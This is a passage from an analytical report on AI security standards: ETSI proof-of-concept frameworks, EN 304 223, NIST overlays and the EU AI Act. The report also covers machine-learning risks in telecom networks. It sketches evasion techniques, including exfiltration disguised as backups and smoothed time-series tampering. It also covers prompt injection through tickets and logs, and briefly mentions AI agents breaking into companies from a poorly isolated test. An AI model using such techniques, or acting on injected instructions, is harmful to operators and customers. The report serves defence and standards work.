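In *Adversarial AI in ICT*, a talk for the Dutch research institute TNO, Zuraniewski (2024) gave an example from information and communication technology in which an AI system misclassifies network traffic from data theft as a backup.

Such a classifier might use the amount of data a connection carries, its duration, its time of day and its destination. A thief who copies 50 gigabytes to an unknown address at noon would stand out. The thief could instead send 10 gigabytes a night for five nights, between two and four in the morning, to a storage provider the company already uses. That takes a steady 1.4 megabytes per second, much like a real backup. This is an evasion attack, but the usual limits on changes to pixels do not apply, and the thief can change the traffic in any way that still delivers the data.

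Two organisations could fill in ETSI's form for this case as follows. The entries are invented and do not describe a TNO proposal.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| PoC title | Hiding data theft from an AI traffic classifier |
| Abstract, including topics and goals | The team will try to copy 50 gigabytes out of a test network while the classifier labels the transfers as backups. It will then retrain the classifier on these transfers and repeat the attack. The goals are to show whether the attack is practical and whether retraining stops it. |
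| Related work items | DTR/SAI-0015 (security testing), RTR/SAI-009 (mitigation strategies) |
| Team member 1 | Research institute; designs the attack; in TC SAI: yes; name and email |
| Team member 2 | Network operator; runs the network and the classifier; in TC SAI: no; name and email |

These are all the fields on the form. The first work item led to TR 104 066, and the second led to ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024). Both were complete by July 2024, so a team applying now would need to propose a revision or link its PoC to current work.

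The proposal meets ETSI's conditions, but it leaves out how many transfers the team will try, how many must succeed and how often the classifier mistakes undisguised theft for backups. If the classifier misses half of all undisguised thefts, the disguise would look more effective than it is.

### TNO's demonstration and the committee's record

The same talk presented a proof of concept with four cloud services, a cloud controller, an AI assistant and a human operator. If the assistant's advice influences the controller, an attacker who misleads the assistant could affect all four services without breaking into any of them. Zuraniewski is a delegate to ETSI's committee, so TNO would need only one partner to form a team.

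TNO had already built a suitable laboratory for attacks on networks. *Elevate security of IoT by using cloud programmability and AI/ML* (Zuraniewski, 2022) describes a virtual copy of a company network, its internet provider, cloud services and connected devices. The researchers infected the devices with a partly disarmed version of the Mirai malware and used AI to detect the resulting attacks. They were also working on attacks against the detector. An attacker could send less traffic to avoid detection, or use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to find the best attack settings.

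A search of public sources found no PoCs registered by TC SAI and no PoC reports, although the committee's wiki or mailing list may contain some. There is therefore no public evidence yet that the procedure has produced the practical knowledge ETSI wanted.

### ETSI's fuller frameworks

ETSI's other groups have much more experience with PoCs. The first framework compared here, *Network Functions Virtualisation (NFV); Proofs of Concepts; Framework* (2013), covers network equipment that runs as software on ordinary servers. It already included sections on success criteria and a report template. The current version is *Network Functions Virtualisation (NFV); Proofs of Concept; Framework* (2019).

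ETSI's *Experiential Networked Intelligence (ENI); Proof of Concepts Framework* (2020) covers AI that helps operators run their networks. Much of its text reappears in ETSI's *Data Solutions (DATA); Proof of Concept Framework* (2025), which covers systems for collecting and sharing data.

| | Securing AI (2024) | Network virtualisation (2019) | Networked intelligence (2020) | Data solutions (2025) |
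|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum team | Two organisations | An operator or service provider, plus two suppliers, an open source community or a research organisation | Two manufacturers and an operator or service provider | Three ICT organisations |
| Reviewers | The whole committee | Chairs of the testing group | Review team and ETSI's testing centre | Review team and ETSI's testing centre |
| Time to reply | Not set | 14 business days | 30 days, or longer if there are questions | 30 days, or longer if there are questions |
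| Success criteria | Not on the form | Optional | On the form | On the form |
| Timeline and venue | Not on the form | Required | Required | Required |
| Report template | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In all three report templates, teams state how far they met each goal, explain any changes to the goals and provide evidence that a physical demonstration took place. Each also has an optional table for gaps in existing standards. The network virtualisation template adds a table for each objective, with the starting conditions, procedure, result and lessons. Its instructions are to keep any scenarios the team did not carry out and explain why, which makes it harder to report only the successes.

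SliceNet's *PoC proposal for Fault prediction and E2E Network Slice Mngmt* (2019) shows the value of a longer form. It proposes a PoC on predicting faults in network slices, which are separate virtual networks on shared equipment. It defines a failure as either an outage or a breach of a strict service requirement, such as a maximum delay. The traffic classifier team could likewise define success as moving all 50 gigabytes within five nights without an alarm.

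TR 104 067 probably contains an editing error. The networked intelligence framework says that a wiki will list "this report", meaning the report on a finished PoC. The same sentence in TR 104 067 has "the present document", which in ETSI's usage means the framework itself. As printed, the wiki would list the procedure instead of the results.

Even the fuller reviews mostly check for completeness. In all three frameworks, ETSI accepts any proposal that contains the required elements. The networked intelligence and data frameworks only recommend that teams describe their test methods, and the success criteria are in a part of the form that the acceptance rules do not mention. ETSI's testing centre can help teams free of charge, but it is not a test laboratory. ETSI lists 44 network virtualisation proofs of concept and says it performed "no verification or test" on any part of them.

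A separate review team is not necessarily independent either. Slides from ETSI (2023) list the seven members of the networked intelligence review team and the main contact for each of its 16 PoCs. Three people are on both lists, but the slides do not indicate whether they helped review their own projects.

### Whether PoCs have changed specifications

PoCs are meant to improve ETSI's specifications under all three frameworks, but documented cases of this are hard to find. In June 2019, for example, China Mobile, Huawei, Intel and Tsinghua University started a PoC on classifying network traffic with AI. ETSI's *PoC 5 final report* (2020) records demonstrations in Beijing, Guangzhou and Sophia Antipolis between September and December 2019. ETSI's *Experiential Networked Intelligence (ENI); ENI use cases* (2019), published that September, includes the same use case. However, the final report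 describes the PoC as a demonstration of the use case, which does not establish that the PoC led ETSI to add or change it.

ETSI's *Report on SDN Usage in NFV Architectural Framework* (2015) comes closer. This specification covers software-defined networking (SDN), in which central software controls how traffic moves. It includes an annex on the use of SDN in ETSI's PoCs and a clause with functional recommendations. ETSI evidently drew on the PoCs for the specification, but the annex alone does not prove that any recommendation came from them.

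### What a PoC can show

*Standardization Process within ETSI* (Gamelas, 2022) places PoCs at the stage of "market awareness and pre-standardization". PoCs are followed by events where companies test whether their products work together, and then by standardised tests, product testing and certification. An ETSI number for a PoC is therefore not evidence that a product is secure.

A single success proves that an attack is possible under the conditions of the demonstration. If the disguised theft succeeds once, the classifier does not always detect it. Such a demonstration can be valuable to an operator that has dismissed the attack as purely theoretical, especially if the test uses the operator's own classifier and realistic traffic.

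Repeating the attack shows how reliable it is, but only in the same conditions. If the classifier labels all 20 disguised transfers as backups and the attempts are independent, the team can be 95% confident that the attack succeeds at least 86% of the time against this classifier on this network. The team can't infer from this how often criminals use the attack or how well it would work against another company's classifier.

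A successful defence is weaker evidence than a successful attack. Even if the retrained classifier catches all 20 transfers, the same attack could still succeed up to about 14% of the time. The thief could also change the timing, size or destination of the transfers. As with image classifiers, the team would need to design a new attack for the retrained model before drawing strong conclusions about the defence.

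Small demonstrations also tend to miss false alarms. If the retrained classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of real backups, a test with 200 backups has an 82% chance of producing no false alarms. On a network with a million backup connections a day, the same classifier would produce about 1,000.

Requiring two organisations helps make a proof of concept realistic, because one can supply the attack and the other a working system. This is not independent replication, since both run the same experiment and benefit if it succeeds.

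### What the framework leaves out

TR 104 067 defines a PoC report as a detailed description of results and findings, but it does not specify what the report should contain. A team could call the theft "successful" without giving the number of attempts. For others to repeat the experiment, the report would have to include the model version, the training data or a description of it, the traffic, the attack code and the settings. The fuller frameworks do not require teams to publish code or data either, although two of them require an explanation of the underlying architecture.

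TC SAI's framework also has no rules for keeping an experiment under control, even though its subject is attacks. The networked intelligence and data frameworks require that people be able to intervene manually at every stage of testing. The tests in which AI agents broke into real companies show why TC SAI's framework needs the same condition. For the traffic experiment, the operator could replace customer records with artificial data and keep a switch that cuts off the transfers.

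The framework's most serious gap is the lack of a procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. A team may find a weakness in a commercial classifier that many companies use. Under step 3, it sends its plan to a mailing list before the committee approves it, and under step 5 it may promote the results publicly. The seven steps do not include warning the supplier first or allowing time for a repair. TR 104 067 links to ETSI's vulnerability disclosure programme, but only for vulnerabilities in the document itself. A careful team would leave the product's name out of the proposal, report the weakness to the supplier and agree on a publication date before presenting the attack.

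## Baseline requirements and how conformity is assessed

ETSI's reports on privacy, security testing and proofs of concept only give advice. Its requirements for securing AI are in EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European Standard for organisations that build AI systems, run them or control their data.

### How advice became requirements

In November 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* with partner agencies from other countries. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. The UK government then drafted a code of practice, consulted on it in 2024 and published it in January 2025. The code is voluntary, so its "shall" provisions apply only to organisations that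 choose to follow it.

ETSI turned this work into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. *Polish presidency AI workshop* (Cadzow, 2025) names the UK consultation as the specification's basis. The specification then went to the national standards bodies for approval as a European Standard, a procedure that ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025. ETSI adopted it as EN 304 223 on 8 December. The national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it.

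techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reports that the UK government plans to update its code to match the European Standard. One sentence in EN 304 223 still shows where the text came from, since it explains the category of end-users by referring to what "the voluntary Code" expects of others.

The move from specification to standard changed what an assessor can demand. The April specification, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), listed 21 outside documents as necessary for applying it, including Google's security framework, software from Nvidia and a beta version of OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. EN 304 223, the standard with the same title, lists these documents as background reading that is "not required for conformance", so a developer can meet the standard without following a competitor's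 internal policy.

### Roles, phases and principles

ETSI assigns most provisions to one or more of three roles. **Developers** create or adapt a model or system. **System operators** build it into their infrastructure and maintain it. **Data custodians** control permissions for the data and are responsible for its integrity. One organisation can have several roles. For example, a software company that trains a fraud detection model and hosts it for a bank is both developer and system operator, and the bank is a data custodian if it decides how its transaction records may be used.

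The other two categories are mainly people the standard protects. End-users are employees or consumers who use the system, such as the bank's fraud team. "Affected entities" should include customers whose payments the system blocks, but ETSI's definition covers individuals and technologies that are "not directly affected" by the system. The word "not" is probably a mistake, because the literal definition excludes the people the system could harm most.

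The 72 provisions fall under 13 principles in five phases. Forty-nine of the provisions contain at least one "shall", and the other 23 only make recommendations.

| Phase | Principles | Provisions | With a "shall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Awareness of threats; 2. Design for security; 3. Threats and risks; 4. Human responsibility | 26 | 18 |
| Development | 5. Assets; 6. Infrastructure; 7. Supply chain; 8. Documentation; 9. Testing and evaluation | 31 | 22 |
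| Deployment | 10. Communication with end-users and affected entities | 5 | 4 |
| Maintenance | 11. Updates and mitigations; 12. Monitoring | 8 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Disposal of data and models | 2 | 2 |

The requirements are unevenly spread. All six provisions on the supply chain contain a "shall", compared with two of six on testing, one of five on human responsibility and one of four on monitoring. System operators "shall log system and user actions", for example, but analysing those logs for signs of an attack is only a recommendation.

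Some requirements are easy to check. For example, developers and system operators have to publish a "clear and accessible" policy on how to report vulnerabilities to them, which an assessor can look for on their websites. Developers also "shall release cryptographic hashes" for model components that they make available to others. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, so a customer can recalculate it to check whether anyone has altered the model since its release. It does not detect a backdoor that was already there, such as the one that makes a face recognition model let in anyone with yellow-rimmed glasses.

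Other requirements depend on judgement. ETSI requires developers and system operators to ensure that systems are "designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks", but does not specify which attacks, how strong they are or how often the system may fail. Even the most robust image classifiers would fail this requirement if "withstand" meant that no attack ever succeeds, since attackers can still fool them on about a quarter of test images. An assessor will probably have to judge whether the developer took reasonable precautions, and two assessors could reach different conclusions.

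### From the testing principle to evidence

Principle 9 covers testing and evaluation. Its first provision requires developers to ensure that everything they release to system operators or end-users has "been tested as part of a security assessment process". The second requires system operators to test before deployment, with the developers' support. The remaining four provisions are recommendations.

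TR 104 128, ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), gives examples of how to meet each provision. It uses four scenarios: a chatbot built on another company's model, a fraud detection system, a large commercial language model and an open-access language model. The table uses the fraud detection scenario. The table's last column is inferred from the examples, because the guide does not cover how to verify conformity.

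| Provision | Force | ETSI's example | Evidence the company could keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.5-1: test all releases | Shall | Test for the evasion attacks in the threat model, and test the application, its interfaces and platform | Threat model, test plan and results for each version |
| 5.2.5-2: test before deployment | Shall | Run evasion attacks against the model | Results dated before the launch |
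| 5.2.5-2.1: use independent testers | Should | Hire accredited outside testers with AI threats in scope | Contract, scope and the testers' report |
| 5.2.5-3: share findings | Should | Report that the system rejects fewer attacks involving sellers the customer already uses | The report sent to operators |
| 5.2.5-4: check whether outputs reveal the model or data | Should | Replace exact results with risk levels | Results of extraction and privacy tests |
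| 5.2.5-4.1: check whether outputs give unintended influence | Should | Limit which inputs operators can change | Access settings and test results |

The example for sharing findings is especially useful because it includes a weakness that an overall success rate would hide. A thief who knows where a customer usually shops could exploit this weakness. An operator aware of it could add another check for payments at those shops.

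Replacing exact scores with risk levels offers less protection. It hides the small changes in score that attacks such as ZOO rely on, but the boundary attack needs only the final label. The company would have to run a label-only attack to find out how much the change helps.

ETSI lists TR 104 066, its report on security testing, as a reference for three of the six provisions. Formal assessments may therefore use the report's methods, but they do not have to, because neither the guide nor the report contains requirements. A company could test with FGSM alone, miss the gradient masking that hides a weakness, and still have a complete set of records.

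### The missing conformance document

EN 304 223 refers readers to TS 104 216, *Conformance assessment for AI*, for guidance on evaluating AI systems against its own provisions. techUK described TS 104 216 as still in development in January 2026, and there is no public evidence that ETSI has published it since, so its method is unknown.

ETSI's standards for connected consumer devices show how AI systems could be assessed against baseline security requirements. EN 303 645 sets the requirements for products such as smart speakers, and TS 103 701 describes how to assess whether a product meets them. The maker declares which provisions the product meets and supplies the details a laboratory needs. The laboratory examines whether the described design meets each provision, then tests whether the product matches the description, and gives a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive.

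Applied to the requirement to test all releases, the same approach might work as follows:

1. The fraud detection company declares that it meets the provision and lists the versions it has released.
2. It supplies its threat model, test plan and results.
3. The assessor checks whether the tests cover each attack in the threat model.
4. The assessor uses hashes to confirm that the company tested the versions it released, and repeats a sample of the attacks.
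5. The assessor gives a verdict.

Suppose the company altered 1,000 fraudulent transactions and the model approved 600 of them. The assessor repeats 100 of the attacks, and the model approves 61. This confirms that the report is accurate and that the company tested the model, so the company meets the provision. Another company whose model approved only 20 of the 1,000 would also meet it.

### Where a system can pass without measured robustness

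The testing requirement comes closest to requiring a measurement, but it sets no pass mark. Neither does the supply chain requirement that organisations "shall re-run evaluations on released models that they intend on using". A hospital could repeat a language model's published tests, get a worse result than the developer did, and deploy the model without breaching this requirement.

Several other requirements let organisations set their own level of protection. Operators apply controls "in line with their corporate risk tolerance", so a company that accepts more risk needs fewer controls. Developers who give outsiders access to a model through an interface must apply controls that mitigate attacks. ETSI suggests limiting the rate of access but does not specify a maximum rate. The roughly 300,000 queries needed for one full ZOO gradient estimate would take an attacker a little over eight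 hours at 10 queries a second, but about seven months at one query a minute.

Developers can also meet a documentation requirement without achieving its purpose. They must record where they got public training data, so that they can investigate if someone later discovers poisoned data. Recording the address of each page and the time of collection is only a recommendation. Suppose an attacker altered a web page for one week in March. A developer who had recorded only "public web pages, spring 2026" could meet the requirement but would not know whether the altered version was in the training data.

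The provisions are still useful, but these gaps limit what a buyer can conclude from a claim of conformity. A buyer who needs a certain level of robustness has to specify in the contract the attacks, the attacker's knowledge and the highest acceptable attack success rate.

### ISO/IEC 27090 and NIST's control overlays

ISO/IEC 27090 will give guidance on security threats to AI systems, including the consequences of each threat and how to detect and mitigate it. Like ISO/IEC 27091 on privacy, it is for organisations of every size that develop or use AI. A team that suspects data poisoning could look up that threat and its countermeasures, whereas in EN 304 223 it would find related provisions under the supply chain, documentation and monitoring. Organisations can be certified against the requirements in ISO/IEC 27001, but not against ISO/IEC 27090, because it is guidance. A European draft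 standard from May 2026 still cited ISO/IEC 27090 as a Draft International Standard, an earlier stage than the final draft ISO/IEC 27091 reached in July.

NIST's control overlays adapt an existing catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, to AI. The catalogue has more than 1,000 controls and enhancements, and an overlay selects and modifies those that matter for a particular use. In an August 2025 concept paper, NIST proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers, and planned to develop them in stages with public comment.

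An assistant that summarises email illustrates the difference in form. EN 304 223 requires that the system have only the permissions on other systems that its function needs, and that the risks of those permissions be assessed. NIST's catalogue has a similar control, least privilege (AC-6). An overlay could add that an assistant that only summarises email should not have access to the "mark as read" tool, which the attacker exploited in the prompt injection test described earlier.

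NIST's controls also contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. For example, the control on penetration testing (CA-8) leaves open how often to test and which systems to include. An overlay can suggest values for these blanks. Specific values make it easier to check whether an organisation did what it promised, but a testing schedule doesn't set a limit on how many attacks may succeed.

| | EN 304 223 | ISO/IEC 27090 | NIST control overlays |
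|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 72 provisions under 13 principles | Guidance on threats and countermeasures | Changes to an existing catalogue of controls |
| Force | Requirements and recommendations, in a voluntary standard | Guidance | Voluntary for most companies; US federal agencies have to use the underlying catalogue |
| Status | Published December 2025 | Draft International Standard in May 2026 | Proposed in August 2025, for development in stages |
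| Assessment | TS 104 216, not known to be published | No requirements to assess | NIST SP 800-53A covers the underlying controls |

One advantage of NIST's catalogue is that SP 800-53A specifies which documents assessors should examine, whom they should interview and which mechanisms they should test. Organisations that already use the catalogue can add AI to their existing assessments, but a small company new to it would probably find 72 provisions more manageable.

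NIST is also preparing a Cyber AI Profile, which organises AI security by the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) reports that ETSI has mapped EN 304 223 to this profile and to Singapore's AI security guidelines. A mapping can save a company from writing the same policy twice, but it does not prove that complying with one document satisfies the other.

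### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the protection must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and model flaws.

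Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. The Act's high-risk list includes models that assess whether a person should get a loan, but expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud. ETSI's fraud detection company could therefore follow EN 304 223 without having any duties under Article 15. A bank could have Article 15 duties for its loan model, and following EN 304 223 might not be enough to meet them.

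NIST, ETSI and the Act each use "model poisoning" for a different attack. In Article 15 of the Act, it means manipulating pre-trained components used in training. A test report that claims protection against "model poisoning" should specify which attack it covers.

The Act requires an "appropriate" level and, like EN 304 223, sets no numerical pass mark. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to develop standards that would give makers a recognised way to meet this requirement.

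### The draft standard for Article 15

prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), is the draft intended to support Article 15(5), the paragraph on cybersecurity. The letters "pr" mark it as a proposed European Standard. Its scope is limited to AI-specific risks, so a maker would need other standards for ordinary matters such as the security of servers.

The draft closely follows the structure of the Act. A provider identifies the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks, then selects measures. Each of the Act's five kinds of problem has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling it. The draft also defines direct and indirect prompt injection, which Article 15 does not name, and has a clause on threats to generative AI.

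The testing part goes further than Principle 9 in EN 304 223, with separate clauses on poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and red teaming. Other clauses cover what the tester assumes about the attacker's knowledge, when in a system's life to repeat tests, and acceptance criteria. If a loan model passed a black-box test, for example, the record would therefore be clearer about what the tester did not assume the attacker could see.

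The draft's stated aim is to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. It is unlikely to contain detailed pass marks for every kind of system, since the acceptance criteria share a single page with four other headings. Providers may use an alternative when a technique is not reasonably attainable, if they justify the alternative in the technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible for a fast-moving field, but assessors will still have to judge whether each justification is good enough.

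National bodies submitted the draft for public comment in 2026, and the German consultation closed on 15 July, according to DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). The comments may not affect the first edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure, adopted in October 2025 to speed up AI standards, that allows a draft to skip the formal vote if the consultation has a positive outcome. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, even a valid objection to its acceptance criteria could come too late for the edition that makers use first.

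### Why EN 304 223 gives no presumption of compliance

EN 304 223 is a European Standard, but following it does not give a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. Only a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal has that effect.

Unlike EN 304 223, prEN 18282 states in its foreword that the Commission requested it and includes an annex relating its clauses to the Act. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry for EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations. Mueck (2026), who chairs ETSI's board, also presents EN 304 223 in *ETSI Activities in Artificial Intelligence and Data* as an example of ETSI's work for global use, separately from its harmonised standards.

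ETSI says in *A world first* that the standard is "positioned to support implementation" of the Act's cybersecurity provisions. This is a reasonable description of its content. A bank could use its threat model, test results and update records as evidence under Article 15, but it would still have to show why they amount to an appropriate level of security for its loan model.

Other AI Act standards are also late. BSI (2026), the British standards body, said in July that EN 18286, on quality management for providers of high-risk AI, was neither published nor cited in the Official Journal. The delay affects providers of some biometric systems, such as those that identify people in a crowd. These providers can choose to assess their own systems if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. If the standards are not available, they need an outside assessor, known as a notified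 body. Providers of most other listed high-risk systems, including loan models, assess their own systems whether or not the standards are available.

Until the standards are ready, providers can use official guidance. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a cybersecurity guide that sets out measures for parts of Article 15 of the EU AI Act, including resistance to attempts to alter how a system is used. Following the guide may help providers explain their decisions, but it does not create a legal presumption of conformity.

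### The delay of the high-risk duties

The duties for listed high-risk uses, such as lending and hiring, were due to apply on 2 August 2026, only 18 days after Germany's consultation on prEN 18282 closed. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

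The delay gives standards bodies 16 more months for the listed uses and 12 more for products, and it gives providers time to design tests before they need to show the results. A bank still has no reason to wait until 2027 to fix a known weakness in its loan model. EN 304 223 is still not a harmonised standard, but a buyer can require it in a contract before the Act's deadlines.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

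The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including software and connected devices. Makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Companies also covered by the AI Act can prepare for both laws together, because its new date for listed high-risk AI is nine days earlier.

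Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI product counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act if the product and the maker's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, and the EU declaration of conformity shows that the product achieves the level of protection required by Article 15. The maker's risk assessment should include AI-specific problems such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks, so a secure update system alone would not be enough for a camera if a sticker could cause its model to misidentify objects.

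A harmonised standard for the Cyber Resilience Act can give a presumption of conformity only for the requirements it covers. Such a standard could help a camera maker with the first two conditions. If it does not cover attacks on models, the maker still needs separate evidence for those attacks, which prEN 18282 could help structure.

Based on the maker's risk assessment and where applicable, the Cyber Resilience Act requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, meaning those an attacker could potentially use under practical operating conditions. This requirement is particularly difficult for AI because testers can find adversarial examples for practically any image classifier, so a strict reading could keep all of them off the market. Under the Act's definition, however, a perturbation that works only on a digital file in a laboratory may not count as exploitable,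 while a printed sticker that fools a camera on the street probably would. A proof of concept could therefore matter legally as well as technically, because it can show that a theoretical weakness works in practice.

### The case for a baseline

A baseline gives buyers and suppliers a common list of security provisions. The AI Standards Hub, a UK initiative, expects organisations to use EN 304 223 in internal policies, supplier requirements and procurement, and expects the standard to make audit evidence easier to produce. A small hospital buying a chatbot probably cannot write its own AI security requirements, but it can ask the supplier to respond to each of the standard's 72 provisions.

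The clear division of roles can also prevent gaps. Without it, a developer might assume that the operator will test for prompt injection, while the operator assumes that the developer already has. EN 304 223 requires both to test. Mueck argues that customers benefit because they can be sure a product's maker has considered the key design principles, instead of having to trust a vaguely documented product.

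Many failures also come from missing procedures. In 2026, AI agents were able to break into real companies because nobody had noticed that a supposedly isolated test was connected to the internet. EN 304 223 requires separate environments, backed by technical controls, for development and model tuning. It does not explicitly require them for evaluation, where the incidents happened, but adding one phrase to the standard would cover it.

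### The objection that conformity certifies process

The main objection to EN 304 223 is that it certifies how an organisation works, while customers want to know how well its AI resists attack. In the earlier example, one fraud detection model approves 60% of altered fraudulent transactions and the other approves 2%, yet both companies can meet the testing requirements. A certificate might even make customers less safe if they take it as proof of robustness and stop asking for test results.

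Defenders can reply that a universal pass mark would be arbitrary. A 2% success rate may be acceptable for an attack that makes a chatbot tell a bad joke, but not for one that makes the chatbot empty a bank account. Measured success rates also depend on which attack is used. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack found weaknesses that earlier tests had missed, and Gray Swan's stronger attacker raised the success rate in coding tests from 9% to 57%. A pass mark written into a standard in 2025 could soon become too easy to achieve, or could reward developers for training against one particular test.

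This reply justifies leaving out a single number for all systems, but not leaving out numbers altogether. A standard could require each developer to set a target before testing, explain it, test with attacks adapted to the system's defences, and publish the result with its uncertainty. For example, the fraud detection company might promise that fewer than 5% of altered transactions will get through in a specified test. An assessor could then fail the company for missing its target, and a customer could reject the target as too weak.

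Good records also make technical checks possible, because an outside tester needs to know which version of a system is in use, where its data came from and what the developer has already tried. However, EN 304 223 only recommends independent testing and sharing the results. Changing both recommendations to "shall" requirements would tie the records more closely to actual security, but it would raise costs for small developers. The standard could reduce those costs by requiring outside tests only for systems that can cause serious harm.

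Even an accurate measurement can go out of date when a model is retrained or an attacker finds a new method. ETSI has a separate specification for automated, continuing conformity assessment, TS 104 008, which it presents as an answer to audits that capture only one point in time (ETSI, 2026). The fraud detection company could use an automated system to rerun a set of attacks after every update and raise an alarm if more than 5% succeeded. This would catch a drop in robustness between annual audits, but only against the attacks in the set, so the company would still need people to look for new ones.

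## How ICT industries use the documents

A company can ignore EN 304 223 and ETSI's other AI security documents unless someone else gives it a reason to follow them. National bodies can adopt a document, other standards can cite it, customers can write it into contracts, auditors can check systems against it, and trainers can teach it.

### From publication to use

National adoption is the best documented of these routes. For EN 304 223, it is due by 30 September 2026. ETSI's standard became valid in Estonia on 31 December 2025, about three weeks after ETSI adopted it, and readers can download it for free. Serbia published ETSI's text unchanged, in English, on 31 March 2026. Adoption puts a standard in the national catalogue but does not oblige any company to use it.

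Whether a cited standard is binding depends on the verb used to cite it. In ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), numbered TS 104 033, platforms "shall" support ETSI's requirements on transparency but only "should" support EN 304 223. A platform maker could therefore comply without following that baseline. However, an assessor might disagree, because ETSI labels the annex that maps the platform to EN 304 223 "normative", its term for the binding parts of a document.

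The only information on the documents' use in contracts, public procurement and audits is the expectations on the AI Standards Hub mentioned earlier. Hall sets these out for the UK government in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, but names no contract, tender or audit. A contract could also go further than the standard. For example, an operator buying a chatbot could make payment conditional on the use of independent testers, which ETSI only recommends.

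Hall also promises training and workshops. The closest documented example is a workshop under Poland's EU presidency where Cadzow (2025) presented the committee's documents. The workshop made people aware of the documents but did not train staff to apply them.

### Machine learning in telecom networks

ETSI's *TR 104 051* (2025) describes how telecom operators use machine learning, how attackers could exploit it and what operators can do about it.

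A 5G network has an analytics function that collects data from the rest of the network and can train models on that data. The function can flag a phone that keeps switching between cells, wakes up at unexpected times or seems to be taking part in an attack. Other models find the causes of faults, predict hardware failures and balance traffic between cells. Language models can sort customers' trouble tickets, propose repairs and help design new networks. ETSI considers traditional machine learning sufficient for many of these tasks. It suggests generative AI for jobs such as writing a new firewall rule after a traditional model has detected a threat.

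| Use | Main attacks | ETSI's countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies | Altered signals, poisoned data, instructions hidden in logs | None listed for this use |
| Finding the cause of a fault | Poisoned data or a backdoor | Training on adversarial examples |
| Predicting hardware failures | Altered readings, poisoned data | More robust training, combining several models |
| Repairing faults automatically | Poisoning that leads to incomplete repairs or vulnerable code | Isolated execution, detection of malicious prompts |
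| Moving phones between cells | Altered signals, poisoned data with a trigger | As for hardware failures |
| Designing networks | Captured prompts, poisoned data, insecure code | Removing sensitive content from prompts |
| Sorting customer tickets | Prompt injection | Cleaning prompts, retrieving answers from prepared material |

ETSI does not rank the attacks. It calls only prompt injection through customers' tickets "high risk", but it mentions altered time series (sequences of measurements over time) most often.

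An attacker can hide changes to a time series by making them smooth. Suppose an attacker can change each of four temperature readings by up to 2 degrees. Changes of +2, −2, +2 and −2 shift neighbouring readings by 4 degrees relative to each other, which looks odd on a graph. Changes of +0.5, +1, +1.5 and +2 shift them by only 0.5 degrees. Both sets of changes have an L∞ distance (the largest change to any one reading) of 2, so a test that limits only this distance would treat them as equally noticeable.

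The attacks also require very different levels of access. Any customer can write a ticket, and anyone with a phone can influence when it connects. An attacker would usually have to get into the operator's equipment to change a disk's temperature readings. ETSI doesn't compare the attacks by access, but an operator deciding what to test first should, and would probably start with the ticket system.

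Some of ETSI's countermeasures do not match the attacks. Training on adversarial examples helps a model resist altered inputs, but ETSI recommends it as a defence against poisoned data and backdoors in fault diagnosis. An operator would also need to check where the training data came from and look for backdoor triggers. For ticket sorting, ETSI says that cleaning prompts and retrieving answers from prepared material can "largely mitigate" the risks. This is optimistic, since attackers succeeded against all 13 models in the prompt injection competition described earlier.

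Combining systems adds another risk. An attacker could send a malformed message containing an instruction, which the network would store in a log. A language model might read the log and propose opening a firewall port, and an automatic repair system might then open it. ETSI says operators of services that combine such components can consider the attacks as "the union" of those on each part. That union would include the hidden instruction but could miss harm caused when one component acts on another's output. An operator could stop the repair system from opening the port automatically by requiring a person to approve any change outside a short pre-approved list.

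ETSI also explains how to send models to phones. The control plane, which carries the network's signalling, offers strong protection, but large models could crowd out that signalling. Sending a 100-megabyte model to a million phones requires 100 terabytes of traffic. The user plane, which carries customers' data, has more capacity, but the operator may have no control over a model that an outside company sends through it. ETSI's hybrid method sends the keys over the control plane and the encrypted model over the user plane. The phone verifies the model before using it.

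### Other telecom bodies

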